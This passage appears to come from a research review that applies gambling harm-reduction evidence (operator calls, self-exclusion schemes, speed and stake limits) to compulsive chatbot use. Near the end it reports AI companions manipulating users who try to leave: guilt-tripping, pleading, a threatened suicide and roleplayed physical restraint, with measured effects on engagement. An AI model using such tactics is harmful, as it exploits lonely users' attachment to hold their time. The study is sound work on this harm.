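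That limit probably helped the effect last. Significantly more people in the phone group lowered their limits than in the other groups, and a lower limit continues to restrict spending after the person has forgotten the conversation. Few chose to stop gambling completely, and only about 1% wanted the helpline's contact details.

Calls reduced losses more than letters did among people who mainly played casino games, while lottery players responded about equally to both. At the end of the call, staff rated 58% of the casino players as ready to change, compared with 26% of the lottery players.

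The trial did not measure harm. It used one operator's records, so it could not detect gambling on foreign sites. More than 93% of participants were still customers a year later, which suggests that most did not take all their gambling elsewhere.

Norsk Tipping chose which customers to call based only on how much they had lost. A risk model might find people earlier, or find those who are in trouble after smaller losses, but the trial shows that a company can start helping without one.

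### Calls from a Swedish operator

Sweden's state-owned operator, Svenska Spel, makes similar calls. It calls customers who have lost more than about €9,000 in a year, those under 25 who have lost more than about €900 in a month, and those whose answers to a self-test indicate high risk. According to *Responsible Gambling Telephone Intervention to High-Risk Gamblers by a State-Owned Gambling Operator*, two or three full-time employees made all the calls during the study period.

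*Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* compared 1,420 customers whom staff reached with 1,504 who did not answer after three attempts. The limit-setting figures below are the ones given earlier:

| In the four weeks after the call | Reached | Not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded themselves | 11% | 8% |
| Set or lowered a limit | 10% | 5% |
| Did not gamble with the operator | 18% | 15% |
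| Fall in average weekly theoretical loss | 25% | 19% |

The difference in the share who stopped gambling could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Losses also fell substantially among people staff never reached, so most of the 25% fall was probably regression to the mean.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the Norwegian trial because people were not randomly assigned to receive a call. It also left out 241 people who answered but did not want to talk. The people who did not answer presumably included many who would also have refused, so the calls may look more effective than they were. The Swedish results seem to offer modest support for the Norwegian ones.

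### Personalised feedback

Automated feedback is much cheaper than a call. *Personalized Behavioral Feedback for Online Gamblers* (Auer and Griffiths, 2016) tested it on Norsk Tipping customers who had lost money in the previous month. The study randomly assigned them to six groups. Five received some combination of their own losses over six months, a comparison with the average player, and advice about responsible gambling tools. The sixth received nothing.

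All five groups reduced their gambling compared with the group that received nothing, on three measures of money. The comparison with other players added no significant benefit. General advice without personal figures also reduced gambling, so the experiment doesn't show that personal figures are essential.

However, only 5,528 of the 17,452 customers selected took part. To see the information, customers had to press a button to agree, and they could close the window instead. This could bring back some of the selection effect, because people who agreed may have been more open to cutting down than those in the comparison group, who had no message to accept or reject.

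Feedback that people sign up for will also tend to lose the users with the most serious problems, because it shows them the most unwelcome facts. Riley and colleagues describe a study in which people who screened positive for gambling problems were more likely than others to quit a feedback tool and to react badly to its notifications. In another, customers who enrolled in a tool and then left had used it for about a week and did not reduce their gambling.

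Some people leave because they are ashamed or distressed, but others think the rating is wrong. Norsk Tipping also required its customers to use Playscan, which gives gamblers a risk rating. In *Gamblers’ Perception of the Playscan Risk Assessment*, some gamblers objected that several people shared their account or that the system ignored their income. Both complaints are reasonable, since account data can't show whether someone can afford a loss. A message about how much someone has lost is harder to dispute than one calling them a problem gambler.

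### What chatbot logs could show

A chatbot company has no record of losses like the one Norsk Tipping used, but its logs contain rough counterparts to several gambling indicators. The examples below are suggestions, and nobody has tested them the way researchers have tested the gambling indicators.

| Gambling indicator | Possible sign in chatbot records | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Several deposits in one session | Buying extra messages repeatedly in one evening | A special occasion |
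| Gambling late at night | Long conversations at 3 am on most nights | Shift work or a newborn baby |
| Raising or removing a limit | Repeatedly cancelling a timer the user had set | An urgent deadline |
| Stakes that climb and then collapse | Deleting a companion and recreating it days later | Experimenting with characters |

The text of conversations could help tell these explanations apart. A user may write that they have missed work, have tried to stop, or have nobody else to talk to. A gambling study cited by Catania and Griffiths found that the frequency and tone of customers' emails helped predict self-exclusion.

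Text can also mislead. A roleplayer may write "I can't live without you" as a line for a character. A novelist may spend months on a story about obsession, and a carer may be asking for someone else. Someone who is ashamed of their use may never mention it.

Even complete logs from one company would not show whether a user slept, kept their job or saw their friends, unless the user wrote about it. The logs also would not include the user's conversations with other companies' chatbots.

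Choosing a label would be as difficult as it is in gambling. Account closures are easy to record, but people also close accounts because of the price, a disappointing update or a better rival. Long hours would be an even worse label, since the model would flag programmers who use the chatbot for work. A company would do better to ask a random sample of users about failed attempts to cut down and about harm to their sleep, work and relationships, then train the model on their answers. It would need to test the model on a new sample later, because an update to the chatbot could change how people use it.

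### Classifiers for emotional reliance

Language models can already search text for signs of problem gambling. *Automatic detection of problem-gambling signs from online texts using large language models* proposes using them to help website operators monitor what people write about gambling. Chatbot companies have built similar programs, called classifiers, that sort users' conversations with their chatbots into categories.

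OpenAI uses a classifier to look for possible signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. From its results, OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment. The definition rightly treats fondness alone as harmless, but it leaves out compulsive users who show no attachment.

Anthropic's researchers also used automated methods to rate the 1.5 million conversations described earlier for signs such as reliance and dependency. This approach suits measuring how common these signs are across many conversations. To decide whether a particular user needs help, a company would have to track that user over weeks, because compulsive use is a pattern and a single emotional conversation may only reflect a bad day.

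Decisions about individuals are even harder because so few users are at risk. If 0.15% of users are at risk, only 2% of the people flagged by a classifier with the sensitivity and specificity in the earlier illustration would be among them. Out of 800 million weekly users, it would flag about 41 million, about 40 million of them wrongly. OpenAI has not published enough about its classifier's accuracy to show how well it avoids this problem.

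OpenAI's stated response is mainly to change what ChatGPT writes. When a user shows signs of emotional reliance, the chatbot should encourage contact with other people. The company reported in 2025 that an updated model met its standard in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version. The test measured the chatbot's replies, so it does not show that users became less dependent, just as an operator's record of messages sent does not show that anyone gambled less.

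A large advantage of changing a chatbot's replies over phoning the user is that a false alarm does little damage. Most people would barely notice a friendly question about their weekend plans. But someone who came to escape loneliness might be hurt by repeated suggestions to see friends, or look for a chatbot that doesn't make them.

### Contacting chatbot users

The Norwegian call would be fairly easy to imitate in writing. A company could ask a user how many hours they think they spent with a companion chatbot last month, show the real figure and ask whether they want next month to be the same. If the answer is no, it could offer to set a timer there and then. The company would do best to ask outside the conversation and not in the companion's voice, because a user may feel rejected if a virtual partner proposes less time together.

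The result would probably be closer to the Norwegian letter than to the phone call, because no human is involved. A chatbot could conduct a motivational interview, but researchers would have to test whether people respond to it as they do to a trained caller. People might also dislike a chatbot advising them about their dependence on another chatbot.

Human calls would be hard to provide on the same scale. A six-minute call to each of the roughly 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate would take 120,000 hours, or about 3,000 staff talking full time for a week. A company could reserve calls for a much smaller group who asked for one after seeing their figures. This would also avoid surprising people with a call about something so private, and those who asked could give a phone number, which many accounts lack.

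### The privacy cost

*Deep technologies and safer gambling*, by Cardoso, Barroso and colleagues, reviews 68 studies of technology for detecting and preventing gambling problems. It lists loss of privacy, misclassified risk and malicious use of data among the main dangers. All of these would be worse with chatbots, because chat records are much more intimate than gambling records.

A risk score would be sensitive even if the company deleted the conversations. A record that someone is emotionally dependent on a virtual partner could hurt them in a divorce or a job application, and the record might be wrong. People who know that software is checking for signs of dependence may also stop confiding in the chatbot. That could help some, but others might lose the only place they felt able to discuss something difficult.

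A chatbot has to process every message in order to answer it, as supporters of monitoring can point out. But users who accept this have not necessarily agreed to let the chatbot keep a judgement about them.

A company can reduce the intrusion by starting with usage times and totals, which reveal much less than text. Night-time use and cancelled timers might be enough to trigger an offer of feedback. The company could then analyse conversations only for users who agree, run the analysis on their own device where possible, and delete the score after a few weeks. This approach is less accurate, since Suh and colleagues' results suggest that totals alone would often pick out the wrong people.

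That loss of accuracy is acceptable if the only action is to offer information. Reading everyone's intimate conversations is much harder to justify, especially if the system is wrong about most of the people it flags. Emergencies such as suicidal messages are different, because the danger is immediate and a single conversation may be enough evidence to act on.

### Using the score to sell more

The information that identifies people at risk also identifies the most profitable customers. Jonsson notes that gambling companies usually treat the customers who lose the most as VIPs and contact them to encourage more gambling. Cardoso and colleagues report that operators tend to use advanced technology to raise revenue and engagement, such as by building player profiles for targeted marketing. *Unmasking Risky Habits* describes how the industry uses machine learning to support tactics that lead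 people into longer and riskier betting.

In focus groups run by Ghaharian and colleagues, people with experience of gambling or AI said that advanced personalisation makes products more engaging but could also be used to target vulnerable people.

A high attachment score could predict which chatbot users will keep paying for a subscription, buy virtual gifts or return after a notification that their companion misses them. If a marketing system learns from past sales and can use the score, it may direct the most offers to the most dependent users because they respond, even if nobody set out to exploit lonely people.

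One safeguard is to keep the score away from the teams and software that handle marketing, notifications and product design. The company could make one exception and use the score to stop promotions to anyone who scores high. This should do little harm to users flagged by mistake, who would miss only some advertising. But outsiders would find it hard to verify this separation, and a marketing model could reconstruct much of the score from hours of use and purchases. An auditor would therefore have to check whether high-risk users receive fewer promotions than other people who use the product as much.

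## Self-exclusion and imposed exclusion

Self-exclusion bars customers from betting for months or years at their own request, whereas a customer who gets a call about their losses can still bet that evening. Self-exclusion mainly suits people who have decided to stop, since someone who only wants to cut down can set a limit.

### Joining, staying out and coming back

Kraus, Loy and colleagues (2022), in *Self-exclusion from gambling*, compared the schemes in seven countries and states. Four of them show how much the rules vary:

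| | How people join | What the exclusion covers | Length | How people return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sweden** | Online, with an electronic ID | Nearly all licensed gambling, online and in venues | 1, 3 or 6 months, or at least 12 | Short exclusions end automatically; the longest continues until the person cancels it |
| **Germany** | Through a gambling operator | Casinos, slot machines and licensed online gambling | Normally at least a year | Written application |
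| **Massachusetts** | In person, with photo ID | The state's three casinos | 1, 3 or 5 years | Interview with a trained adviser |
| **Victoria, Australia** | An application that names each venue | Slot machines at the named venues | 6 to 24 months | Early return after six months, with an interview and proof of counselling |

The Swedish scheme, Spelpaus ("gambling break"), began in January 2019. A person logs in to a government website, confirms their identity and chooses an exclusion period, which they can extend but not shorten. Every licensed operator must check the register when someone opens an account or logs in, and before sending them personal marketing. Operators made an average of 30.4 million checks a day, according to Kraus and colleagues.

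This design avoids two weaknesses of older schemes. People can exclude themselves without visiting a casino or gambling site, where they might be tempted to play, and they cannot then switch to another licensed operator. In Victoria, by contrast, someone who excludes themselves from five venues can still enter a sixth.

Identity checks matter as much as coverage. *One Decade of Self Exclusion* (2010), a study of 113 people who had excluded themselves from Missouri casinos, found that half of those who tried to get back in succeeded. Online operators can check every login against an exclusion list, but casino staff may have to recognise a face in a crowd.

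Spelpaus, Sweden's national self-exclusion service, had about 110,000 people enrolled by early 2025, roughly 1% of the country's population. Not all of them are problem gamblers. *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* (Tjernberg, Helgesson and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people who had used the service. One woman had excluded herself partly because a relative with a severe gambling problem wanted to use her accounts. Another participant needed a 12-month exclusion to qualify for debt relief.

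### What happens to people who enrol

People usually gamble less after they exclude themselves. In one study that Riley and colleagues review, symptoms of problem gambling fell over six months, but fell less among the fifth of participants who tried to break their exclusion.

*Evaluation of the Massachusetts Voluntary Self Exclusion Program* (Nelson, Kleschinsky and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern among 46 people interviewed 6 to 12 months after they enrolled. About 80% said they were gambling less, and their mental health and relationships had improved. But more than 70% still gambled, and only a third of those who had planned to quit completely had done so. The interviews covered 46 of the 263 people who had enrolled, and those who were struggling may have been less willing to take part.

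Much of this may be regression to the mean, because people tend to enrol at a low point. The Massachusetts enrollees who gave figures had lost a median of $12,250 in the previous year.

An Australian study in Riley and colleagues' review makes a fairer comparison, between people who had excluded themselves and people who had only had counselling. The self-excluders' average PGSI score fell from 16.9 to 5.6 over about a year. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly at any point, so acknowledging the problem and seeking help may account for much of the fall. But self-excluders were more likely to have given up the form of gambling that caused them the most trouble. The study began with only 86 people in these groups and lost about four in ten of them.

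The largest comparison, *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* (Luquiens, Dugravot and colleagues, 2019), used records from the French poker site Winamax. It compared 4,887 people who excluded themselves for the first time with 4,451 customers of the same sex and similar age who had held accounts for about as long.

| Average over four weeks | Self-excluders | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
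| Money lost before exclusion | €398.50 | €12.90 |
| Money lost a year after exclusion ended | €32.30 | €4.20 |
| Hours played before exclusion | 32.8 | 3.5 |
| Hours played a year after exclusion ended | 6.3 | 1.3 |

Luquiens and colleagues found that self-exclusion had a significant effect on both money and time. The self-excluders' losses fell by 92%, compared with 67% in the other group. But the self-excluders had been losing about 30 times as much, so their losses had much more room to fall.

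The researchers therefore also compared just the heaviest spenders in each group, who had lost more than €170 in four weeks. Among them, self-exclusion had no significant effect on losses (p = 0.072). Only 79 people in the comparison group had lost that much, so this result does not show that exclusion fails for heavy spenders. Among the customers who had played for the most hours, exclusion did reduce playing time, although the effect was small (d = 0.34).

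### The seven-day trial

A French team led by Caillon, who also ran the pop-up trial in Nantes, tested self-exclusion in a randomized trial. *Online gambling's moderators* describes the plan for the trial, in which half of 60 problem gamblers would exclude themselves from one site of their choice for seven days. An evaluator helped them do it, and they could extend the ban when the week ended. The researchers followed up after 15 days and two months.

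The exclusion did not change how much money or time people spent gambling, but according to Riley and colleagues it did reduce craving. *The Efficacy of Voluntary Self-Exclusions in Reducing Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) also reports that participants became less likely to believe that they could control the outcome of a game or that they were unable to stop.

The fall in craving is useful evidence against the idea that blocking gamblers makes them want to gamble more. But a week away from one site is a very mild form of exclusion, and participants could still gamble elsewhere. The trial also left out people with the most severe problems. It provides little evidence of how a year's exclusion from every licensed operator would affect someone in serious debt.

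Better trials are hard to run because researchers can't ethically assign someone who asks for a year's exclusion to a control group that keeps gambling. Recruiting people who haven't asked would mean testing exclusion on people who may not want it. A practical alternative is to exclude everyone who asks and randomise the details, such as whether they get a follow-up call or have to wait before returning. Nelson and colleagues recommend such experiments.

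### How many people gamble anyway

The best-known Swedish figure comes from *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020), which surveyed 997 people who had gambled online at least ten times in the past year. Of the 65 who had used Spelpaus, 38% had gambled while excluded. Because this group was so small, the true figure could plausibly be from about 26% to 50%.

*Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) repeated the survey in 2022. Two other studies used records from an addiction clinic in Malmö: *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling* (Håkansson and Åkesson, 2022) and *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* (Miles, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023).

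| Study | People | Self-excluders with an answer on record | Gambled while excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Håkansson and Widinghoff | Frequent online gamblers, 2020 | 65 | 38% |
| Håkansson and Komzia | Anyone who had gambled in the past year, 2022 | 133 | 49% |
| Miles and colleagues | Clinic patients, 2019–2021 | 105 | 64% |
| Håkansson and Åkesson | Clinic patients, January to September 2021 | 60 | 68% |

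The rise from 38% to 49% could have happened without Spelpaus becoming easier to get around. Both surveys asked whether people had ever gambled while excluded, and by 2022 they had had two more years to do so. The self-excluders in the second survey also had more serious gambling problems, with 56% in the highest PGSI band compared with 40% in the first. The rise is also small enough to be due to chance.

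The clinic figures are higher partly because people for whom exclusion was enough have less reason to seek treatment. The two clinic studies also share many patients, so they are not independent evidence.

Not all of this gambling involved getting round the register. In the 2020 survey, 36% of those who gambled while excluded had bought lottery tickets in shops, which Spelpaus does not cover, while 52% had used online casinos. Tjernberg and colleagues cite a Swedish Gambling Authority survey in which 25% of self-excluders had gambled with unlicensed operators, which is probably a better guide to how often people get round the system. Among the clinic patients, most of those who gambled while excluded used unlicensed websites, and 14 of the 67 in the longer study used someone else's identity.

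Kraus and colleagues report that only 13% of people under a lifetime exclusion had not gambled at all since enrolling, an average of 6.1 years earlier. This figure comes from the Missouri study and counts any gambling, including forms that the casino ban did not cover. But most participants reported gambling less and having fewer problems, so treating a single lapse in six years as failure is too strict.

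Riley and colleagues describe a study in which more than two-thirds of French online poker players returned after their first self-exclusion. They broke no rule, because the exclusion had ended. But Luquiens and colleagues note that most of the returning players in an earlier study excluded themselves again, after gambling more intensively than they had the first time. For those players, the exclusion seems to have postponed the problem.

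### Length, coverage and treatment

The length of a self-exclusion appears to make a large difference to whether gamblers return. Hopfgartner and colleagues studied 3,203 customers of a British online casino who excluded themselves between January 2021 and August 2022. Of those who chose up to 38 days, 75.3% returned to the site, compared with 0.9% of those who chose 90 days or more.

Several things besides length could explain this gap. Someone who chooses a year is probably more determined to stop than someone who chooses a month. The data also ended in August 2022, so people with long exclusions had less time to come back. British rules may matter, since a long exclusion generally stays in force until the customer asks to return, while a short one lapses. The records also can't show how many people had moved to another casino.

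Customers who came back from a short exclusion bet about as much as similar customers who had never left. The exclusion neither raised nor lowered their betting after they returned. Half of those who returned did so within a week.

In an exploratory analysis of 46 people in Massachusetts, those who chose longer terms cut their gambling less than others did. Those with the worst problems chose the longest terms, but the result is still a reason not to attribute the British gap to length alone. A sensible scheme would offer long exclusions prominently without requiring them, because someone afraid to commit to a year may accept a month.

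The reasoning for wider coverage is clearer, though no trial has tested it. Riley and colleagues describe a scheme whose users found it most helpful to be able to exclude themselves from many venues at once. About a third still broke the exclusion. Those who kept to it mostly feared the embarrassment of being caught, which would not deter someone gambling alone on a phone.

People can add other safeguards, such as asking their bank to block gambling payments. Zolkwer, Dymond and Singer (2023), in *Voluntary Self-Exclusion and Contingency Management*, note that nobody knows whether combining safeguards works better than using one. A bank block should at least stop some payments to unlicensed sites that ignore the register.

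Evidence conflicts on whether treatment helps people who self-exclude. In Missouri, those who also had treatment or joined a self-help group did better, though this may reflect a selection effect. In Massachusetts, treatment after enrolment was not linked to gambling or mental health at follow-up, but the group was very small and many had already had treatment before enrolling.

Some of the Swedish users thought Spelpaus should lead directly to support, because they were reluctant to look for it themselves. This is a reasonable request, since people who exclude themselves have admitted a problem and are doing something about it, and offering them help takes little effort.

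Many schemes are weakest when the exclusion ends. Several Swedish users had waited for that moment so they could gamble immediately, and one said the advertising resumed as soon as the exclusion was over. They suggested a notice period of one to three months, a low deposit limit for returning customers or a compulsory phone call. In Finland, an indefinite online ban already ends only three months after the customer asks to lift it. Information alone seems less promising, since Riley and colleagues report that an online tutorial for returning gamblers had no observable effect.

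Even a well-designed scheme reaches few of the people who need it. Kraus and colleagues cite an estimate that 5% of Germans with a current gambling disorder were on the exclusion register in 2020. They conclude that self-exclusion can help individuals but can't substantially reduce harm across a population. They also argue that it lets companies deflect blame by pointing to the exclusion form whenever a customer is ruined. That criticism is fair where governments rely on exclusion instead of stronger rules, but it is no reason to withhold exclusion from people who want it.

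### Exclusion by a family or an operator

Someone other than the gambler can sometimes impose an exclusion. Swiss casinos must exclude customers they believe are gambling beyond their means, and the ban applies at every casino in the country. In Singapore, relatives can apply for an exclusion. Riley and colleagues report that families there who thought the exclusion had worked described relief, better finances and better relationships.

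Imposed exclusion reaches people who would never exclude themselves. In a Swiss study that Riley and colleagues review, gamblers under imposed exclusion had spent more time and money on gambling than those who chose exclusion, but they did not cut down by more. Many in both groups kept gambling at casinos across the border. *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System* (Lischer, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes a later survey in which excluded gamblers were more likely to be in debt than other gamblers.

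Operators have little incentive to exclude paying customers. In German venues, only 1% of exclusions were imposed, and staff responded properly to signs of a problem in 7% of cases.

A chatbot company that suspended adults for heavy use would act on weaker evidence than a casino, since it can't see whether the use is doing harm. Letting relatives apply for a suspension would be worse, because a controlling partner could use this to cut someone off from a confidant, and the company could hardly investigate without examining private conversations. Relatives worried about an adult can instead encourage them to exclude themselves, as some did in Sweden.

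### Deleting a chatbot account

On most chatbots, the closest option to self-exclusion is deleting the account, which is a poor substitute. Deletion ends the record of the relationship, but the person can usually open another account within minutes, using a different email address if necessary.

Deleting an account can also erase stories or months of conversation with a companion that the user wants to keep. Someone who is unsure may put off leaving because the loss is permanent. A better tool would lock the account for a period the user chooses and preserve its contents, with a separate option to erase them. As with Spelpaus, the user should be able to extend the lock but not shorten it.

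A company could make self-exclusion harder to evade by refusing new accounts that use the same phone number, payment card or device as the locked one. It could block only the details of people who had asked to be locked out, without asking anyone else for identification. A determined person would still get around the block with a borrowed phone, and the company might occasionally block a relative who shares the device. But the block only has to last until the urge passes, so it could help even if it is imperfect.

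Moving to another service is harder to prevent. The Dutch figures showed that this is difficult to measure even among gamblers with verified accounts. Chatbot users can copy a character's description, and sometimes their old conversations, into a competitor's app. They can also run an open-weight model, one its developer has released for anyone to download, on their own computer. This requires no account, so no company can exclude them.

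How often people switch to another chatbot probably depends on what kept them using the first one. A roleplayer who loves inventing scenes can continue with almost any capable model. Someone attached to a particular companion may find that a copy feels wrong, which would make switching less satisfying but losing the original more painful. Running a model at home also takes some skill and suitable hardware, which may be enough to stop a person who is acting on impulse.

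Switching to another chatbot does not always mean that exclusion has failed. A person who leaves a romantic companion chatbot and then uses a general assistant to plan meals has not relapsed. Researchers would need to ask what people use the new service for and whether they still feel unable to stop.

### What a shared register would need

A register for chatbots could work like Spelpaus. An independent body would hold the list, and every company would check it at login and before sending notifications. Regulators would need the power to fine companies that let excluded people in.

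They would also have to decide which products to include. Chatbots are now part of search engines, office software and phones, so a ban on all of them would shut people out of ordinary work. The register would have to be limited to companion apps and to features such as romantic roleplay in general assistants. Those assistants would then need to detect such conversations for people on the register, and they would sometimes make mistakes.

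The greatest drawback of a self-exclusion register for chatbots is that all users would have to prove their identity. Swedish gambling companies already had to identify their customers, so Sweden's register, Spelpaus, added little intrusion, but a chatbot register would end anonymous use. If 1% of people enrolled, as in Sweden, about 99 others would have to prove their identity for each person who enrolled.

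A trusted identity service could reduce the loss of privacy by telling a chatbot company only whether a visitor is on the register. But everyone would still need to prove their identity to the service, and somebody would still hold a list of people who consider themselves dependent on a chatbot.

The benefit looks small compared with that drawback. A quarter or more of Sweden's self-excluders gamble elsewhere, in a market where operators need licences and have to handle payments. Chatbots can be free and based anywhere, so evasion would probably be more common. Requiring adults to prove their identity for the sake of a register does not seem worthwhile on present evidence.

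A block on the user's side could achieve much of what a register would. A phone maker could let people block all companion apps and websites on all their devices for six months, with no early cancellation. A bank could refuse their payments to the companies that run these services. Only people who want the block would take part, so nobody else would lose their anonymity. The block would not cover a borrowed computer, but a register would also miss a model running locally on that computer.

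### When a companion disappears

Exclusion from a chatbot may end a relationship that the user values, even if that relationship also harms them. Three changes by companies show how people can react.

In February 2023, Replika's developer removed erotic roleplay from the app with little warning. Users wrote that their companions had become cold or seemed like strangers, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide prevention resources. In March, the company restored the earlier version for people who had joined before February. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that many users felt their companion had lost its identity. Those who felt this were more likely to mourn the loss and to think less of the "new" companion.

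OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model many users found warm, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. It then retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to save the model and found that some people had lost a companion and others a tool they had built their work around. Lai argues that taking away users' choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest.

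The third case was an imposed exclusion. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, and planned to lower the limit as the date approached. It offered other activities instead, such as interactive stories, and introduced age checks to enforce the rule. The decision followed lawsuits from families who said the company's chatbots had harmed their children, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide.

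These cases leave little doubt that a sudden loss can cause real distress. They are weaker evidence of how many people suffer it or for how long, because people who are upset post more than people who are not. Distress also does not prove that the relationship was good for the person or that ending it was a mistake. Someone may grieve for a month and then sleep better and see more of their friends. Finding out whether users are better off afterward would require following them for months, including those who never post.

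The companies, not the users, made all three decisions. People who ask to be excluded may react differently. Participants in Tjernberg and colleagues' study often described relief, and one man said he could relax "because you have given away the control to something else". It is unknown whether a person leaving a companion chatbot would feel the same, but the contrast is a good reason to let adults choose the timing themselves.

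### Leaving gradually

Character.AI's approach was the most gradual of the three, with nearly four weeks' notice, a falling limit and something to do instead. That seems kinder than an overnight change. But every minor on the service lost open-ended chat at the same time, so no one can say whether the falling limit reduced distress or prolonged it. Teenagers could also have moved to other apps.

Gambling research offers no direct answer, because exclusion normally starts at once. This makes sense for gamblers, since every further session can cost them money. Someone leaving a chatbot loses less by taking another fortnight, and may need the time to save their writing or tell a friend. But a person who has repeatedly failed to cut down may find it harder to keep making small decisions about their use for a fortnight than to be locked out immediately, and may spend the time bargaining with themselves.

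A company could therefore offer both an immediate and a gradual exit. The immediate exit would lock the account that day. For the gradual one, the user would choose an end date within a few weeks, and the company would reduce their daily time until the account locked automatically. Once the user had confirmed the date, they could bring it forward but not postpone it. Users could download their conversations before the account locked, although some would be better off leaving them there.

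What replaces the companion probably matters more than how quickly the user leaves. The people on Reddit who had recovered often described new outlets, and the man who replaced his virtual lovers with sisterly figures changed the relationship without ending it. A person who talks to a companion mainly because nobody else is awake will still be alone at that hour after the account locks. The exit page could help them plan for that hour by listing a friend to message, a local group or a support line.

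A chatbot company should handle a user's return as carefully as the exclusion itself. The Swedish users' suggestions would also suit chatbots. The company could require a month's notice before unlocking an account and start the returning user with a low time limit. It should also avoid prompts to come back, such as a notification that the companion has missed the user, which would resemble the gambling adverts that resumed as soon as Spelpaus expired.

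## Changing the product: speed, rewards and prompts to stay

Self-exclusion keeps a person away from a product without changing it. The alternative is to change the product so that it is easier to stop using, which affects every user.

### Speed, stakes and jackpots

Several features of gambling products influence how much people lose and how easily they stop. A fast game lets players bet more often and leaves them less time to think between bets. A near miss, such as two jackpot symbols with the third just off the line, is a loss that looks almost like a win. A jackpot gives each bet a small chance of winning a very large prize.

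Speed and stake size together determine how quickly a player can expect to lose money:

expected loss per hour = bets per hour × average stake × house edge

Britain now limits both the speed and the stakes of online slots. Since October 2021, each spin has had to last at least 2.5 seconds. In April 2025 the government capped stakes at £5 a spin, and in May it set a lower cap of £2 for players aged 18 to 24. Someone who bets the maximum without pausing can still stake £7,200 an hour, or £2,880 if they are under 25. With a house edge of 5%, the expected hourly losses are £360 and £144. The caps prevent the most extreme losses but still allow harmful ones.

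Riley and colleagues found only one study of slower play. Researchers assigned 1,002 experienced online gamblers to a roulette wheel that ran at normal or reduced speed. Those with the slower wheel bet less money but played for longer.

Slowing a game can make a player stay longer but stake less in total. A player who bets £1 a spin, four times a minute, and stops after ten minutes stakes £40. At half the speed, the same player might stay for 15 minutes and stake £30.

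That tradeoff usually helps gamblers but could hurt compulsive chatbot users, who mostly lose time and sleep. A slower chatbot might keep someone up later to finish the same conversation, and a company that counted only messages would record this as an improvement.

The expiring jackpot described earlier removed a reward without slowing the game itself, but players slowed down once they could no longer win it. A companion app could similarly stop awarding points after a user's first half-hour each day. But the reported result concerns only speed, and the roulette experiment showed that slower play can also mean longer play.

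### Features that hold chatbot users

Some chatbot apps borrow features from games and social media, such as notifications, streaks that reward daily visits, and paid extras. Features of the chatbot's own replies also keep people talking.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a method for evaluating undesirable chatbot behaviour, includes a checklist of "engagement hooks", such as cliffhangers, unfinished topics that give the user a reason to return, and remarks that make the user feel guilty for having been away. The checklist also includes phrases such as "come back anytime", which are ordinary politeness in most conversations, so a count of hooks alone would be a poor measure of harm.

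Chen and Hiniker (2026) report more serious examples in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed for a more intense relationship. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up.

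The study shows that some commercial companions produce such behaviour, but not how common it is, because the researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and also approached people who had posted about their experiences.

AI companions are not necessarily more habit-forming than other apps. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming, so a simple game can evidently bring people back without offering a relationship.

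### What happens when users say goodbye

Unlike slot machine players, chatbot users often say goodbye before they leave, which gives the chatbot a chance to persuade them to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond to these goodbyes.

The researchers first sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps. They used GPT-4o to write the user's side of a short conversation, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" after four exchanges. Two people then judged whether the reply was emotionally manipulative.

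The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The first five apps sold premium extras at the time and Flourish did not, but six apps are too few to show that the business model caused the difference.

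The chatbots' most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, demanding an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, and roleplaying physical restraint. These replies came after only four exchanges in a new conversation, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges (the neutral reply was slightly different) and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

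| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
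| Pleads with the user to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting significantly longer than the neutral one. The paper reports up to 14 times more engagement, which is roughly the ratio for messages. Time spent chatting rose by at most 82 seconds, or about sixfold.

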